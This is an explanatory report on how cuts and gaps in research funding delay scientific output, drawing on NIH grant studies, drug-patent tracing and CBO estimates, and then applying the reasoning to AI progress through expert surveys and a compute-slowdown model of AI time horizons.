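The NIH's standard research grant, the R01, lasts four or five years, and then the scientist has to apply for a renewal. The money for an approved renewal sometimes arrives late, and more than 20% of renewals between 2005 and 2018 involved a gap of over 30 days. *Science, interrupted* (Tham 2023) compares laboratories that had such a gap with laboratories whose money arrived on time. Both groups had their grants renewed, so the comparison avoids the usual problem that funders cut the weakest projects.

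Laboratories with only one R01 began to spend less about three months before the old grant expired. In the worst month they spent 96% less than the comparison laboratories, and they took about nine months after the expiry to catch up. Over 16 months they spent 52% less, a loss equal to more than eight months of normal spending, although the gap in funding may have lasted only weeks. Laboratories with several R01s kept their spending steady because they could pay people from another grant.

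Tham's estimates are too imprecise to show whether the funding gaps reduced publications. A laboratory that is short of money can still write up experiments it has already finished, so any drop in publications may be too small to detect.

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked university payrolls to tax records and the census. After a funding gap, people from laboratories with a single R01 grant were 3 percentage points more likely than those in the comparison group to have no job in the United States. The difference appeared immediately and lasted at least five years. It was 6.1 points for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and there was no effect on faculty. About half of those who stopped working in the United States had left the country, and they rarely published again.

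Those who stayed in American jobs earned 20% less than their counterparts in the comparison group, so they had not simply moved to better-paid work in industry. Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. One scientist described a technician who had taken another job by the time the money came.

The NIH does not choose at random which renewals to delay, and it may handle its preferred projects first. But the two groups had similar records before the delays, and adjusting for how often scientists had to resubmit their applications made little difference to the results. Laboratories with several grants showed no effect, which also suggests that the lack of money, not the quality of the scientist, caused the effect in other laboratories.

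An effect of 3 percentage points means that about 97 of every 100 people did what they would have done anyway. In the earlier example of a field whose effort grows by 7% a year, a permanent loss of 3% of effort would delay a technology due in year 36 by about five months. Even a loss of that size would require every laboratory to depend on a single grant and nobody to replace the people who left. A cut to a whole field could do much more damage, because people who lost their jobs in one laboratory could not move to a nearby one.

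### Temporary cuts in narrow fields

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues looked for such cuts in federal programmes for narrow fields, like cardiovascular disease. They found 61 programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered. Political accidents often caused these falls, for instance when Congress reserved money for unrelated purposes and an agency had to cut spending elsewhere. They followed about 1,300 people at 22 universities who had relied on these programmes, and compared them with 16,700 who relied on programmes without such a cut.

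The average programme's funding fell by about half and recovered within three years, but the researchers' own federal funding stayed 28% lower on average. Those who needed a new grant while programme funding was low did not get one, and some of their teams broke up or found other sponsors. Companies replaced part of the lost money, so total funding fell by 14%.

Publications fell by about 15%, starting in the second or third year. The losses were concentrated among basic and highly cited papers, which other scientists were most likely to build on. The lag is another reason to doubt that the 2001 policy could have halved American stem cell papers in the same year, although the timing is imprecise and the data cover only biomedical papers.

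By contrast, the chance that a researcher who lost funding would be named as an inventor on a patent in a given year roughly doubled, and it remained higher for at least five years. Other inventors cited these additional patents less, and companies owned more of them. Babina and colleagues think the main reason is that companies usually demand rights over the research they pay for, while federal agencies leave researchers free to publish or start a business. Measuring progress by patent counts alone would make the cuts look beneficial.

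The chance that a researcher would work at a brand-new high-technology company fell by about 80%. The estimate is statistically significant, but the exact percentage is unreliable because so few researchers work at such companies. Only 0.23% of the researchers in the study did in an average year. In a group of 1,300, that is about three people a year before the cut and fewer than one afterwards. The tax records do not identify founders, so some of these people may have joined as employees.

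Babina and colleagues counted a cut only if the programme's funding later recovered, which excludes any field whose money never returned. Their results therefore describe interruptions of a year or two. They suggest that even a brief cut can have effects that outlast it, but they can't show what happens to a field that loses half its funding for a decade.

### The American grant terminations of 2025

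In 2025 the US government cancelled many NIH and National Science Foundation grants. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) compares NIH awards to members of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Their total funding was similar in the two years, but competing awards, for which scientists apply against one another, declined. Success rates at the National Cancer Institute fell more sharply for proposals on new technology than for those on biology or clinical research.

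Steady total funding can hide a decline in new awards for a while, because existing grants continue to pay out. The decline affects new researchers first, since most of them need a first R01 to set up a laboratory. The paper warns that the decline threatens the long-term future of medical physics research, but this is a projection, whereas the award figures are measurements.

*Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) examines how the NIH's 2025 reviews of its awards changed what the government counts as minority health research. As the title indicates, a project could keep its funding and still drop out of the count. Comparing official spending on minority health research before and after the reviews would then overstate the loss. Renamed projects cause the same problem in the history of AI.

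If the terminations take as long to affect publications as the cuts Babina and colleagues studied, the effect would begin in 2027 or 2028. It could come sooner because a cancelled grant stops work in progress, while those cuts mostly hurt people who needed a new grant. Departures should be visible earlier, in payroll and tax records for 2025 and 2026. Any figure published so far for lost discoveries, including estimates of the drugs that would be lost under a proposed 40% cut in the NIH budget, has to come from a model or from past experience.

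### How quickly output falls, who leaves and who recovers

Spending on staff and supplies falls within months of a gap in funding, and some people leave at once. The number of papers falls later and by less, partly because researchers finish work they have already begun and find other money. Publication counts from the first year or two after a cut will therefore understate its effect.

Researchers who leave after losing funding are mostly at the start of their careers. Faculty have long contracts and university salaries, while students and postdoctoral researchers often depend on a series of grants for their pay. A field can therefore keep nearly all its well-known scientists and still lose many of the people who would have run its laboratories 15 years later. None of these studies follows researchers long enough to measure that loss.

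A second source of money protected researchers in every case. A late renewal had little effect on American laboratories that held another R01, Harvard's stem cell scientists had support from donors, and some Soviet scientists received money from George Soros. This suggests that a cut by a single funder does less harm in a field that others want to support. These studies probably understate the harm when all funders withdraw together, as nearly happened in American machine translation after 1966.

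### Why fewer papers need not mean a later technology

A 15% fall in papers does not imply a delay of any particular length, because a technology may depend on a few projects that the cut either spares or stops entirely. The stem cell limits could have harmed treatments more than papers. Most of the cell lines that qualified for federal money had grown alongside mouse cells, which contaminated them and made them less suitable for use in patients. Scientists could publish many papers on these cells without getting much closer to a treatment, so a full recovery in the number of papers would not show that the delay to treatments had disappeared.

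Private money could also keep a treatment in development while federally funded researchers fell behind. Geron paid for its own development work and gave the first patient cells made from human embryonic stem cells in October 2010. The cells came from one of the old lines, so a company could overcome the contamination. A year later Geron ended the programme to save money. Its finances probably affected the treatment's timing more than the limits on federal grants did.

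Researchers may also find another approach. In 2007 Thomson's group in Wisconsin and Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto reported that they had turned ordinary human cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells, without using an embryo. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't capture research that takes an entirely new direction. If the limits encouraged some scientists to look for this alternative, part of the apparent loss was a change of approach, and that change may have brought some uses of stem cells forward. The timing alone does not show that the limits had this effect, since biologists had good reasons to want such cells under any policy.

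The effect on a technology can also be larger than the effect on papers. The cuts that Babina and colleagues studied mainly removed the basic, highly cited work that later inventions draw on. If one of the missing papers would have solved a problem holding up a whole field, the delay could last years, and a count of papers would not show it. Most missing papers would not have mattered this much. Identifying the papers that do requires tracing finished products back to the research behind them.

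## Tracing drugs and productivity back to the grants behind them

Patents on new drugs cite scientific papers, and those papers usually acknowledge the grants that paid for the research. Economists can therefore trace a drug back to the grants behind it and ask which of them a funder with a smaller budget would not have awarded.

According to Sampat's *Taking Stock*, Congress asked a committee in 1960 whether NIH research was so promising that putting it off "would be likely to delay progress in medical discovery". The committee recommended more funding. It also argued that federal funds had not displaced private ones, but its evidence was the overall trend in spending, which has many causes. The question became urgent again in 2025, when the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH budget by almost 40%.

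### Removing grants from the past

In *What if NIH funding had been 40% smaller?* (*Science*, September 2025), Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat examined what would have happened if the NIH had been that much smaller for decades. Clancy points out in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that a non-specialist can easily follow the method.

Panels of scientists score applications to the NIH, and the agency mostly funds those with the best scores. The four economists took the grants it awarded to outside researchers from 1980 to 2007 and labeled the 40% with the worst scores "at risk", because a smaller NIH would presumably have refused them. They then searched the patents on 557 small-molecule drugs (compact chemical compounds, often taken as pills) that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2000 and 2023. They looked for patents that acknowledged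 a grant directly or cited a paper that a grant had funded.

The table uses the counts in the Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

| Link between a drug's patents and the NIH | Drugs | Share of the 557 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge any NIH funding | 40 | 7% |
| Acknowledge an at-risk grant | 14 | 3% |
| Cite a paper from any NIH grant | 331 | 59% |
| Cite a paper from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51% |
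| At least a quarter of citations are to at-risk research | 65 | 12% |

The patents of 51.4% of drugs cite at-risk NIH research, and those of 59.4% cite any NIH research. Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut may thwart new medicines* mistakenly gives 59.4% as the share of drugs whose patents would have lost citations.

The list of at-risk grants is an estimate. A news summary, TagTeam's *Study*, notes that the economists assumed every NIH institute would take the same 40% cut. Officials also do not follow the scores strictly. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* covers 39,337 applications for new R01 grants, of which the NIH funded 17.4%. It funded most of the applications with the best scores and progressively fewer as scores worsened. The poorly scored projects it funded differed from the other applications, so officials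 probably chose them for particular reasons. A smaller NIH might still have funded some of these and rejected others with better scores.

### What a link can prove

A company may cite a paper because its drug could not exist without the paper's discovery, because the paper describes a routine lab method, or because its lawyers want to distinguish the invention from earlier work. The economists acknowledge that a citation does not mean the drug "could never have been developed in its absence", according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*.

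The figure of 51% sounds as though half of all drugs depended on the weakest grants, but simple arithmetic produces something like it. Suppose each NIH-funded paper has a 40% chance of coming from an at-risk grant, whatever its subject. A drug whose patents cite four such papers then has this chance of citing at least one at-risk paper:

1 − 0.6^4 = 87%

Of the 331 drugs whose patents cite any NIH paper, 286 (86%) cite an at-risk one. So the 51% mostly reflects how widely drug patents cite NIH research, and doesn't show that half the drugs would have disappeared.

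The direct acknowledgements give a similar result. Of the 40 drugs that acknowledge NIH funding, 14 (35%) acknowledge an at-risk grant. That is close to the 40% expected if reviewers' scores had no bearing on which funded projects led to drugs, although 40 drugs are too few to be sure. *'Alternative history' shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that the economists also found drugs linked to at-risk research to be no less valuable than others. Funders usually try to cut the weakest projects, so the study's most useful result is probably that the funded projects with the worst scores seem to have been about as productive as the rest.

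The threshold of a quarter of citations is meant to identify drugs that relied heavily on at-risk research. This is reasonable, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and a citation count does not measure importance, since a drug could depend entirely on one of 50 cited papers.

Direct acknowledgement is stronger evidence because it means a grant contributed to the patented invention itself. Other counts using similar links give similar results. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs approved 2010–2019* reports that 10.9% of the drugs had an NIH-funded patent and lists earlier estimates of public funding at around 9%. These figures leave out research that companies used without any government-funded inventor taking part. The Good Science Project notes that more than 90% of the patents in the FDA's main drug listing mention no government funding, while laboratory managers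 say that public science informs over 40% of industrial research projects. Patent links can also include irrelevant patents. *The Relative Contributions of NIH and Private Sector Funding to the Approval of New Biopharmaceuticals* warns that some NIH-supported patents it traced to products may have had little or nothing to do with those products.

Gleevec, a chronic myeloid leukaemia drug approved in 2001, is one of the drugs whose patents cite at-risk research. Brian Druker, who developed it, told Fierce Biotech that his work would have been impossible without earlier NIH-funded research, including the discovery of the faulty protein that the drug blocks and methods for examining chromosomes and cloning genes. His account is good evidence that Gleevec needed public research, but it doesn't show whether Gleevec needed the 40% of grants with the worst scores, or whether another laboratory would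 have produced the same knowledge a little later.

The study also leaves out vaccines, gene therapies, other biological drugs and medical devices. It follows citations back only one step, so it misses any grant that led to a drug through a second discovery. It also doesn't count the scientists who would never have had a career if funding had been cut. These omissions make the effect of a cut look too small, although counting every linked drug as lost would make it look too large. The economists are probably right that deep cuts in the past would have meant "substantially fewer medical innovations", but we can't tell from the links they found how many fewer.

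### Why the study gives no delay in years

Patent and approval dates record only what actually happened, so we can't use them alone to work out how late each drug would have been without the grants. To measure a delay, we would also need to know when somebody else would have made the missing discovery, but the method removes past grants without replacing them with anything.

A patent citation can link a drug to a grant, but it doesn't show how much later the drug would have arrived without the grant. Suppose an at-risk grant paid for a discovery in 1990 that led to a drug in 2005. If a laboratory in another country would have made the discovery in 1992 without the grant, the drug might have arrived in 2007. If the company was also waiting for a manufacturing method that became available only in 2003, the drug might still have arrived in 2005. If nobody else was working on the problem, the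 drug might not exist today.

Historians could narrow this down by looking for rivals who were close to the same result, but doing so for hundreds of drugs would take a lot of work. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that people should take the analysis seriously even if they don't take it literally.

### The Congressional Budget Office's estimate

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) instead worked forwards, from a funding cut to the number of drugs it would prevent. Several legislators had asked about a permanent 10% cut in NIH funding, and CBO replied in *How Changes to Funding for the NIH … Would Affect the Development of New Drugs* (2025).

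CBO concentrated on preclinical research by scientists outside the NIH. It estimated that cutting funding for this research by 10% would reduce the number of drugs ready for phase 1 trials, the first tests in people, by 4.5%. The reduction would take 12 years to reach its full size. A drug then takes about seven years on average to get from phase 1 to approval, so the full drop in approvals would appear about 19 years after the cut.

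CBO expects about 44 new drugs a year in the United States without the cut. With the cut, it expects 1 fewer new drug in the first decade, 9 fewer in the second, and 20 fewer in the third and in each later decade. Over the first 30 years, that is 30 fewer drugs out of about 1,300.

The 4.5% and 12-year figures match a 2012 study that CBO cites, by the economist Margaret Blume-Kohout. She found that a lasting 10% rise in NIH funding for a disease led to about 4.5% more drugs for that disease entering phase 1, after a lag of up to 12 years. But she found no such increase in phase 3 trials, the large and expensive tests that come before approval. CBO assumes that losing 4.5% of candidates eventually means losing 4.5% of approved drugs. The true loss is smaller if most of the lost candidates would have failed before phase 3, or if some of the extra drugs in Blume-Kohout's data came from researchers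 who had switched from other diseases.

CBO's estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the rest of the NIH budget. About 15% of the NIH's research spending in 2020 went to clinical trials and related work. CBO says that cutting trials would reduce the number of drugs sooner than cutting basic research would, but it did not calculate the size of this effect. The estimate also leaves out the NIH's own preclinical research and the training of scientists.

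Companies might respond by spending either more or less on preclinical research. They spent $40 billion on it in 2022, so they could afford to replace some of the lost work, but they might spend less if universities gave them fewer discoveries to develop. CBO did not try to predict their response. It also considered it an important uncertainty whether the projects that lost funding would have been more or less likely than average to lead to a drug. The study by Azoulay and his co-authors suggests that they would have been about average.

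The legislators also asked about a cut of 35% to 38%, but CBO declined to give a figure. Multiplying its estimate by four would give an 18% loss for a 40% cut, or about eight drugs a year, but little experience supports extending the estimate that far. The largest fall in the NIH budget in recent history, before adjusting for inflation, was 5% in 2013. A much deeper cut could close whole laboratories, because many of their costs are fixed.

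### Turning missing drugs into months

A loss of output becomes a delay if one asks when a given number of drugs will have arrived. Suppose companies would have introduced 50 new drugs a year, and a cut reduces this to 48. The 500th drug would have arrived after ten years. Now it takes:

500 / 48 = 10.42 years

The delay keeps growing as long as the lower rate continues, so the 500th drug arrives five months late and the 1,000th arrives ten months late.

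The next table does the same with CBO's estimate, assuming that approvals are spread evenly within each decade. The delay is the time needed to make up the missing drugs at the subsequent approval rate.

| Years since the cut | Drugs missing so far | New drugs a year afterwards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 43.1 | 8 days |
| 20 | 10 | 42 | 2.9 months |
| 30 | 30 | 42 | 8.6 months |

After that, the delay grows by about 17 days a year. If approvals returned to 44 a year once ten drugs were missing, the delay would stop growing but stay at a little under three months, unless companies later worked faster than they would have without the cut.

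The conversion is an average over all drugs, which is misleading when the drugs are very different. Suppose 48 of the 50 drugs planned for a year arrive on time and the other two arrive ten years late. The average delay is 2 × 10 / 50 = 0.4 years, again about five months, but no drug is five months late. Most patients notice nothing, while those who need one of the two late drugs wait ten years. A ten-year delay to Gleevec would have mattered enormously to people with chronic myeloid leukaemia but hardly changed the total number of new drugs.

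The error can go the other way too. If the missing drug is the fifth of its kind, patients can take one of the other four, and treatment is not delayed. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the NIH's institutes, said in a comment that Common Dreams reprinted that the lost drugs are more likely to be the first to work in a new way. CBO's model counts every drug equally, so it cannot show which case is more likely.

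CBO also estimated the effects of a much simpler delay, in which the FDA would take nine months longer to review applications for chemically made drugs. Each of these drugs would arrive nine months late. Approvals would drop sharply in the first year, as most of that year's approvals moved into the next, and then return to about their old yearly number, apart from a few drugs that companies would abandon because of the higher cost. Yearly approvals after the first year would therefore show almost no sign of the delay. By the arithmetic in the table, a 10% NIH cut would take about 30 years to put the total number of drugs as far behind.

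### From grants to patents and productivity

*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat, 2019) uses a natural experiment created by the NIH's funding rules to test whether NIH money causes companies to invent more. The panels that score applications each cover a scientific field, while the institutes that pay for the research mostly cover diseases. An application's chance of funding depends partly on how it ranks within its own panel, so a good application can miss out because its panel happened to receive many better ones, while a similar application to another panel succeeds. As a result, some combinations of disease and scientific field get extra money by luck.

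The economists compared research areas that narrowly won NIH money with areas that narrowly missed it, and counted the later company patents that built on the research. An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more patents. The comparison makes this much better evidence of cause and effect than a citation alone.

This finding and Babina and colleagues' finding that researchers became more likely to patent after losing federal funding can both be true. Babina and colleagues counted patents by the researchers who lost the money, whereas Azoulay and colleagues counted patents by any company that built on the research. A cut could easily push individual scientists towards company work and still leave companies with less science to use.

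The 2019 result can't simply be scaled up. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that it concerned small changes at the margin. At the same rate, the administration's proposed cut of nearly $18 billion would mean almost 5,000 fewer patents a year, but the study doesn't show that the rate would hold for a cut of that size. Patents also differ greatly in value, and most never lead to an approved drug.

Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied the whole economy in *The Returns to Government R&D*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper first released in 2023. It is difficult to tell how government research spending affects growth because politicians may spend more when the economy is strong, or when they fear it is weak. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore read the history of research appropriations for five federal agencies, including the NIH, since the Second World War. They separated changes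 made in response to economic conditions from those with other causes, such as rivalry with the Soviet Union in space, and tracked business productivity after the changes with other causes.

Increases in non-defence research led to more innovation and eventually to higher productivity, though the productivity gains appeared mostly after about eight years. The paper found no comparable gain from defence research. It attributes between a fifth and a quarter of the growth in business productivity since the war to government-funded research, depending on the version.

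Such a result can also be expressed as a delay. If productivity grows by 1% a year and a cut leaves it 0.5% below its counterfactual, the economy reaches each level of productivity about six months late. But this delay is an average over everything businesses produce, so it doesn't show when any one technology arrives. The estimate is also less certain than the one for NIH patents, because there have been few big changes in appropriations and much else can affect productivity in the decade after each one.

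### A crop that took 50 years

Agriculture has some of the longest research lags that economists have measured. Julian Alston and colleagues compared public agricultural research in 48 American states with farm productivity from 1949 to 2002. In their preferred model, a year's research had its greatest effect 24 years later and continued to have some effect for 50 years.

Several steps delayed the spread of hybrid corn after George Shull described his experiments on crossing pure lines of corn in 1908. The crosses gave high yields, but the seed was too expensive to sell until another breeder found a cheaper way to produce it about ten years later. Breeders then had to develop separate varieties for different climates, and farmers had to be persuaded to buy new seed every year. American farmers grew hardly any hybrid corn in the early 1930s, but by about 1960 almost all the corn they grew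 was hybrid.

The lag in the statistical work is partly an assumption. Research budgets change slowly, so economists cannot estimate a separate effect for each of 50 years. They have to choose a smooth curve that rises and falls, then find the version that best fits the data. With the curve Alston and colleagues preferred, about 1% of the total effect of a year's research appears in the first ten years, and about a quarter in the first 20.

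### Why a long lag hides the harm

When the lag is long, the products that reach the market just after a cut come from research done before it. Solar manufacturers could keep using research results from the 1970s for several years after the American programme shrank. CBO estimates that one drug out of about 440 would be missing in the first ten years after a cut, a loss too small to notice.

Even the full effect would be hard to see in the number of approvals, which varies from year to year. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, while CBO expects an average of 44 a year. If approvals varied only by chance around that average, the total over 44 years would typically differ from the expected total by about 44 drugs. A loss of two drugs a year would add up to 88 over the same period, just enough to distinguish from chance. An analyst would need more than four decades of data after the cut had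 taken full effect, and would have to know what the average would have been without it.

A long lag also makes it easy to blame the wrong budget for a drop in drug approvals. If Congress cut the NIH's budget in 2027 and restored it in 2032, approvals would look normal throughout the cut. The drop would come mainly in the 2040s, when funding might be generous. Somebody comparing budgets with approvals in the same years would conclude that the cut did no harm and that the later money was wasted. Azoulay expects cuts made now to start having effects in roughly 15 years, and expects those effects to grow.

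A funding cut should reduce grants and staff first, then the number of drugs entering phase 1, and, years after that, the number of approvals. The earlier measures are less closely connected to what patients receive, but anyone who waits for approvals to fall will find out too late to prevent the loss.

### What Congress decided

The President asked Congress to cut the NIH's budget for fiscal 2026 by 39.4%, to $28.35 billion, according to Harvard's *Congress Moves to Finalize FY26 Appropriations* (2026). Congress instead passed the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026, which President Trump signed on 3 February 2026. The act gave the agency $47.5 billion, an increase of 1%, according to the NIH's *Notice of Fiscal Policies in Effect for FY 2026* (2026). Harvard's figure is $47.2 billion, since totals differ slightly in what they include.

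The number of grants fell even though the budget was steady. In fiscal 2025, 5,885 researchers won R01 grants, down 24% from 7,720, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. One reason was that the administration had told the NIH to pay for more multiyear grants in full at the start, which leaves less money for other applicants that year. For fiscal 2026, Congress limited this practice by barring the NIH from committing more money to the later years of grants than it had in 2025.

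The new money was also slow to reach laboratories. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *NIH funding in limbo as OMB misses 30-day deadline*, reported in early March that the White House budget office had not yet released the funds. By then the NIH had made about 30% of its usual number of new awards and competitive renewals for that point in the year. An analyst who measured research effort by the enacted budget would miss both of these declines and the grant terminations of 2025.

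*House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC by $1 billion* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the President asked for a $5.2 billion cut to the NIH for fiscal 2027, while the House Appropriations Committee approved a 0.2% increase in June. The requested cut is about 11% of the NIH budget, so CBO's estimate for a permanent 10% cut would be a fair guide to its effects if Congress made it permanent. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 16 November, which gives the NIH $49 billion, according to WWNR Radio's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects in Federal Spending Bill*. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reported on 24 November that the full Senate had not passed any of the year's regular spending bills. A temporary measure funded the government until 11 December, largely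 at 2026 levels.

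## What a fall in spending would do to AI timing

The evidence on how a future fall in spending would affect AI timing comes from experts' judgements and forecasting models. Economists cannot trace AI systems that companies have yet to build back to their funding, as they can trace an existing drug back to its grants.

### What researchers think halved inputs would have cost

AI Impacts has surveyed machine learning researchers several times about the future of their field, and has also included a group of questions about the past. In one of these, from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it asked respondents to "Imagine that over the past decade, AI research had half as much funding", so that an average laboratory with $20 million a year would have had only $10 million. Respondents then estimated how much less progress in AI capabilities they would have expected.

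In other versions of the question, respondents imagined half as many researchers, half as much work on training datasets, or half as much progress in algorithms. In the hardware version, the cost of computing fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20, which is roughly half as far on a logarithmic scale.

| Change over the past decade | Median estimate of lost progress | Years behind after ten years |
|---|---|---|
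| Half the researcher effort | 25% | 2.5 |
| Half the funding | 35% | 3.5 |
| Half the work on training datasets | 50% | 5 |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 5 |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold, not 20-fold | 60% | 6 |

The last column assumes that AI would otherwise have progressed at a steady pace. A field that makes 35% less progress in ten years has made 6.5 years' worth of progress, so it is 3.5 years behind. In the ideas production function, if halving the funding cuts speed by 35%, λ is about 0.62, since 0.5^0.62 is 0.65. The answer about researcher effort implies a λ of 0.42. Both values are well below 1, so respondents expected diminishing returns.

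AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 replied. Each received a random selection of questions, so fewer than 738 people answered any one of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes an October 2023 survey that repeated the five questions and drew 2,778 respondents. Cheaper computing again came first. The paper reports that progress in algorithms, which had tied for second a year earlier, now ranked near the bottom with researcher effort. The 2025 journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, repeats only the finding about hardware.

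### How far to trust the answers

Many more respondents than expected answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the questions. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tests its questions by asking people to think aloud as they answer, but that evidently didn't remove the problem.

The medians are also hard to reconcile with one another. If the contributions of hardware, algorithms and data add together, halving all of them would halve progress, and halving only one would reduce it by less than half. Yet the median answer for halving hardware alone was a 60% reduction. A researcher could defend that answer by arguing that the biggest achievements came late in the decade and needed every input at once. In 2022, 56% of respondents thought that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it.

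Small changes in wording have large effects elsewhere in the survey. In 2023 some respondents estimated the probability that machines would outperform people at every task by given dates, while others estimated when that probability would reach given levels. The first group's answers implied an even chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. The answers about halved funding also can't be checked, because they concern a counterfactual.

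The question concerns a field that was half as large all along, so even a correct answer would not describe a collapse. In a growing field, halving the funding at every point is much like delaying it. If funding doubled every two years, a field with half the money would spend in 2022 what the real field spent in 2020, and its spending would lag by two years however large the budgets were. A sudden halving of a large budget would also bring disruption, such as dismissals and abandoned projects, that a field half as large all along would have avoided.

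*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) asked experts the reverse question, how much faster AI research would go with unlimited computing power, and 51.2% expected the pace to at least double. They answered before companies had built the large language models that now use most of the computing power, so their answers may be a poor guide to current research.

Grace and colleagues took the fairly even spread of answers across the five inputs as evidence against a common view that cheap computing is the main cause of AI progress. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses data on hardware and human work and finds instead that Moore's law is the dominant factor. If AI advances mainly because chips get cheaper, it will continue to advance after a funding cut as long as somebody improves the chips, but if it advances because companies buy many more chips every year, it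 will slow down when they stop.

### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the second possibility into a forecast. They use the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds at half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of leading systems doubled about every seven months, and the compute that developers used also grew exponentially.

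Their model starts with two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

- Y is the time horizon.
- C is training compute.
- A measures the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms get twice as much out of the same computation, A has doubled.
- E is experimental compute, the computation researchers use to try out new methods.
- F is whatever relationship connects A · C, called effective compute, to the time horizon.

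The second equation is the ideas production function, with 1 − β in place of φ and experimental compute as the only research effort. The first implies that

growth of Y = ε · (growth of C + growth of A)

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

The growth of A depends on E. Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows faster than the algorithms can match, this fraction rises and algorithmic progress speeds up. If the algorithms get ahead, the fraction falls and progress slows. The rate settles down only when A^β and E^λ grow equally fast, which gives

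growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's total research compute. All three quantities grow at the same rate, so

growth of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of total research compute

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if ε stayed constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. With the appendix's values of 0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β, the time horizon is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.885, so ten times as much compute would make it about 7.7 times as long. Nearly half of that effect comes from better algorithms, so a shortage of compute slows progress in this model more than the loss of some large training runs alone would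 suggest.

To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Time horizons, mostly inferred from scores on other tests, rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. The horizons levelled off slightly among the largest models. Adjusting for models trained on too little data for their size raised the share of variation explained to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive because it comes from only two families.

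The claim that compute caused the growth depends on the two equations, because anything else that grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, such as the number of AI researchers, would fit the record about as well.

### The delay under OpenAI's projected spending

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue afterwards and that chips would keep improving at their 2018–2025 pace. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and then more slowly.

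AI systems with a 50% time horizon of one month then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than on the old trend. The delay comes entirely from slower growth in OpenAI's spending, which never falls in this scenario.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. Suppose that time horizons double every seven months until 2028 and every 14 months after that. A milestone due before 2028 arrives on time. A milestone that needs three more doublings after the slowdown comes 21 months late, and one that needs six comes 42 months late. A system's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so when growth slows, the 80% horizon needs more doublings to reach a given length.

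In the paper's appendices, adding human researchers to the second equation changes the result only slightly. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, because staff numbers keep rising. Allowing ε to fall as systems grow, as the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data suggests it might, has a much larger effect, increasing the delay to a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability from two years to seven.

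The model also excludes the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. If AI systems could do the work of thousands of researchers and improve algorithms without much more compute, progress might accelerate even as spending fell. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic research, and they say their forecast holds only until such acceleration begins. METR (2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey about a related possibility, that growth in effective compute accelerates threefold by 2029. The median AI expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record of prediction) gave it 8%. Most respondents therefore thought it unlikely, but the experts' figure is too high to ignore.

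### A worked slowdown

Suppose that time horizons start at 16 hours and double every four months. A time horizon of 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work, is five doublings away and arrives in 20 months. If the growth rate of compute halves, time horizons double every eight months and the same milestone arrives in 40 months.

The same reasoning applies to deeper cuts if we also assume that compute grows fourfold a year, doubling every six months, and that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years. If developers then hold their spending flat, their compute doubles only every two years. That is a quarter of the old growth rate, so time horizons double every 16 months instead of every four.

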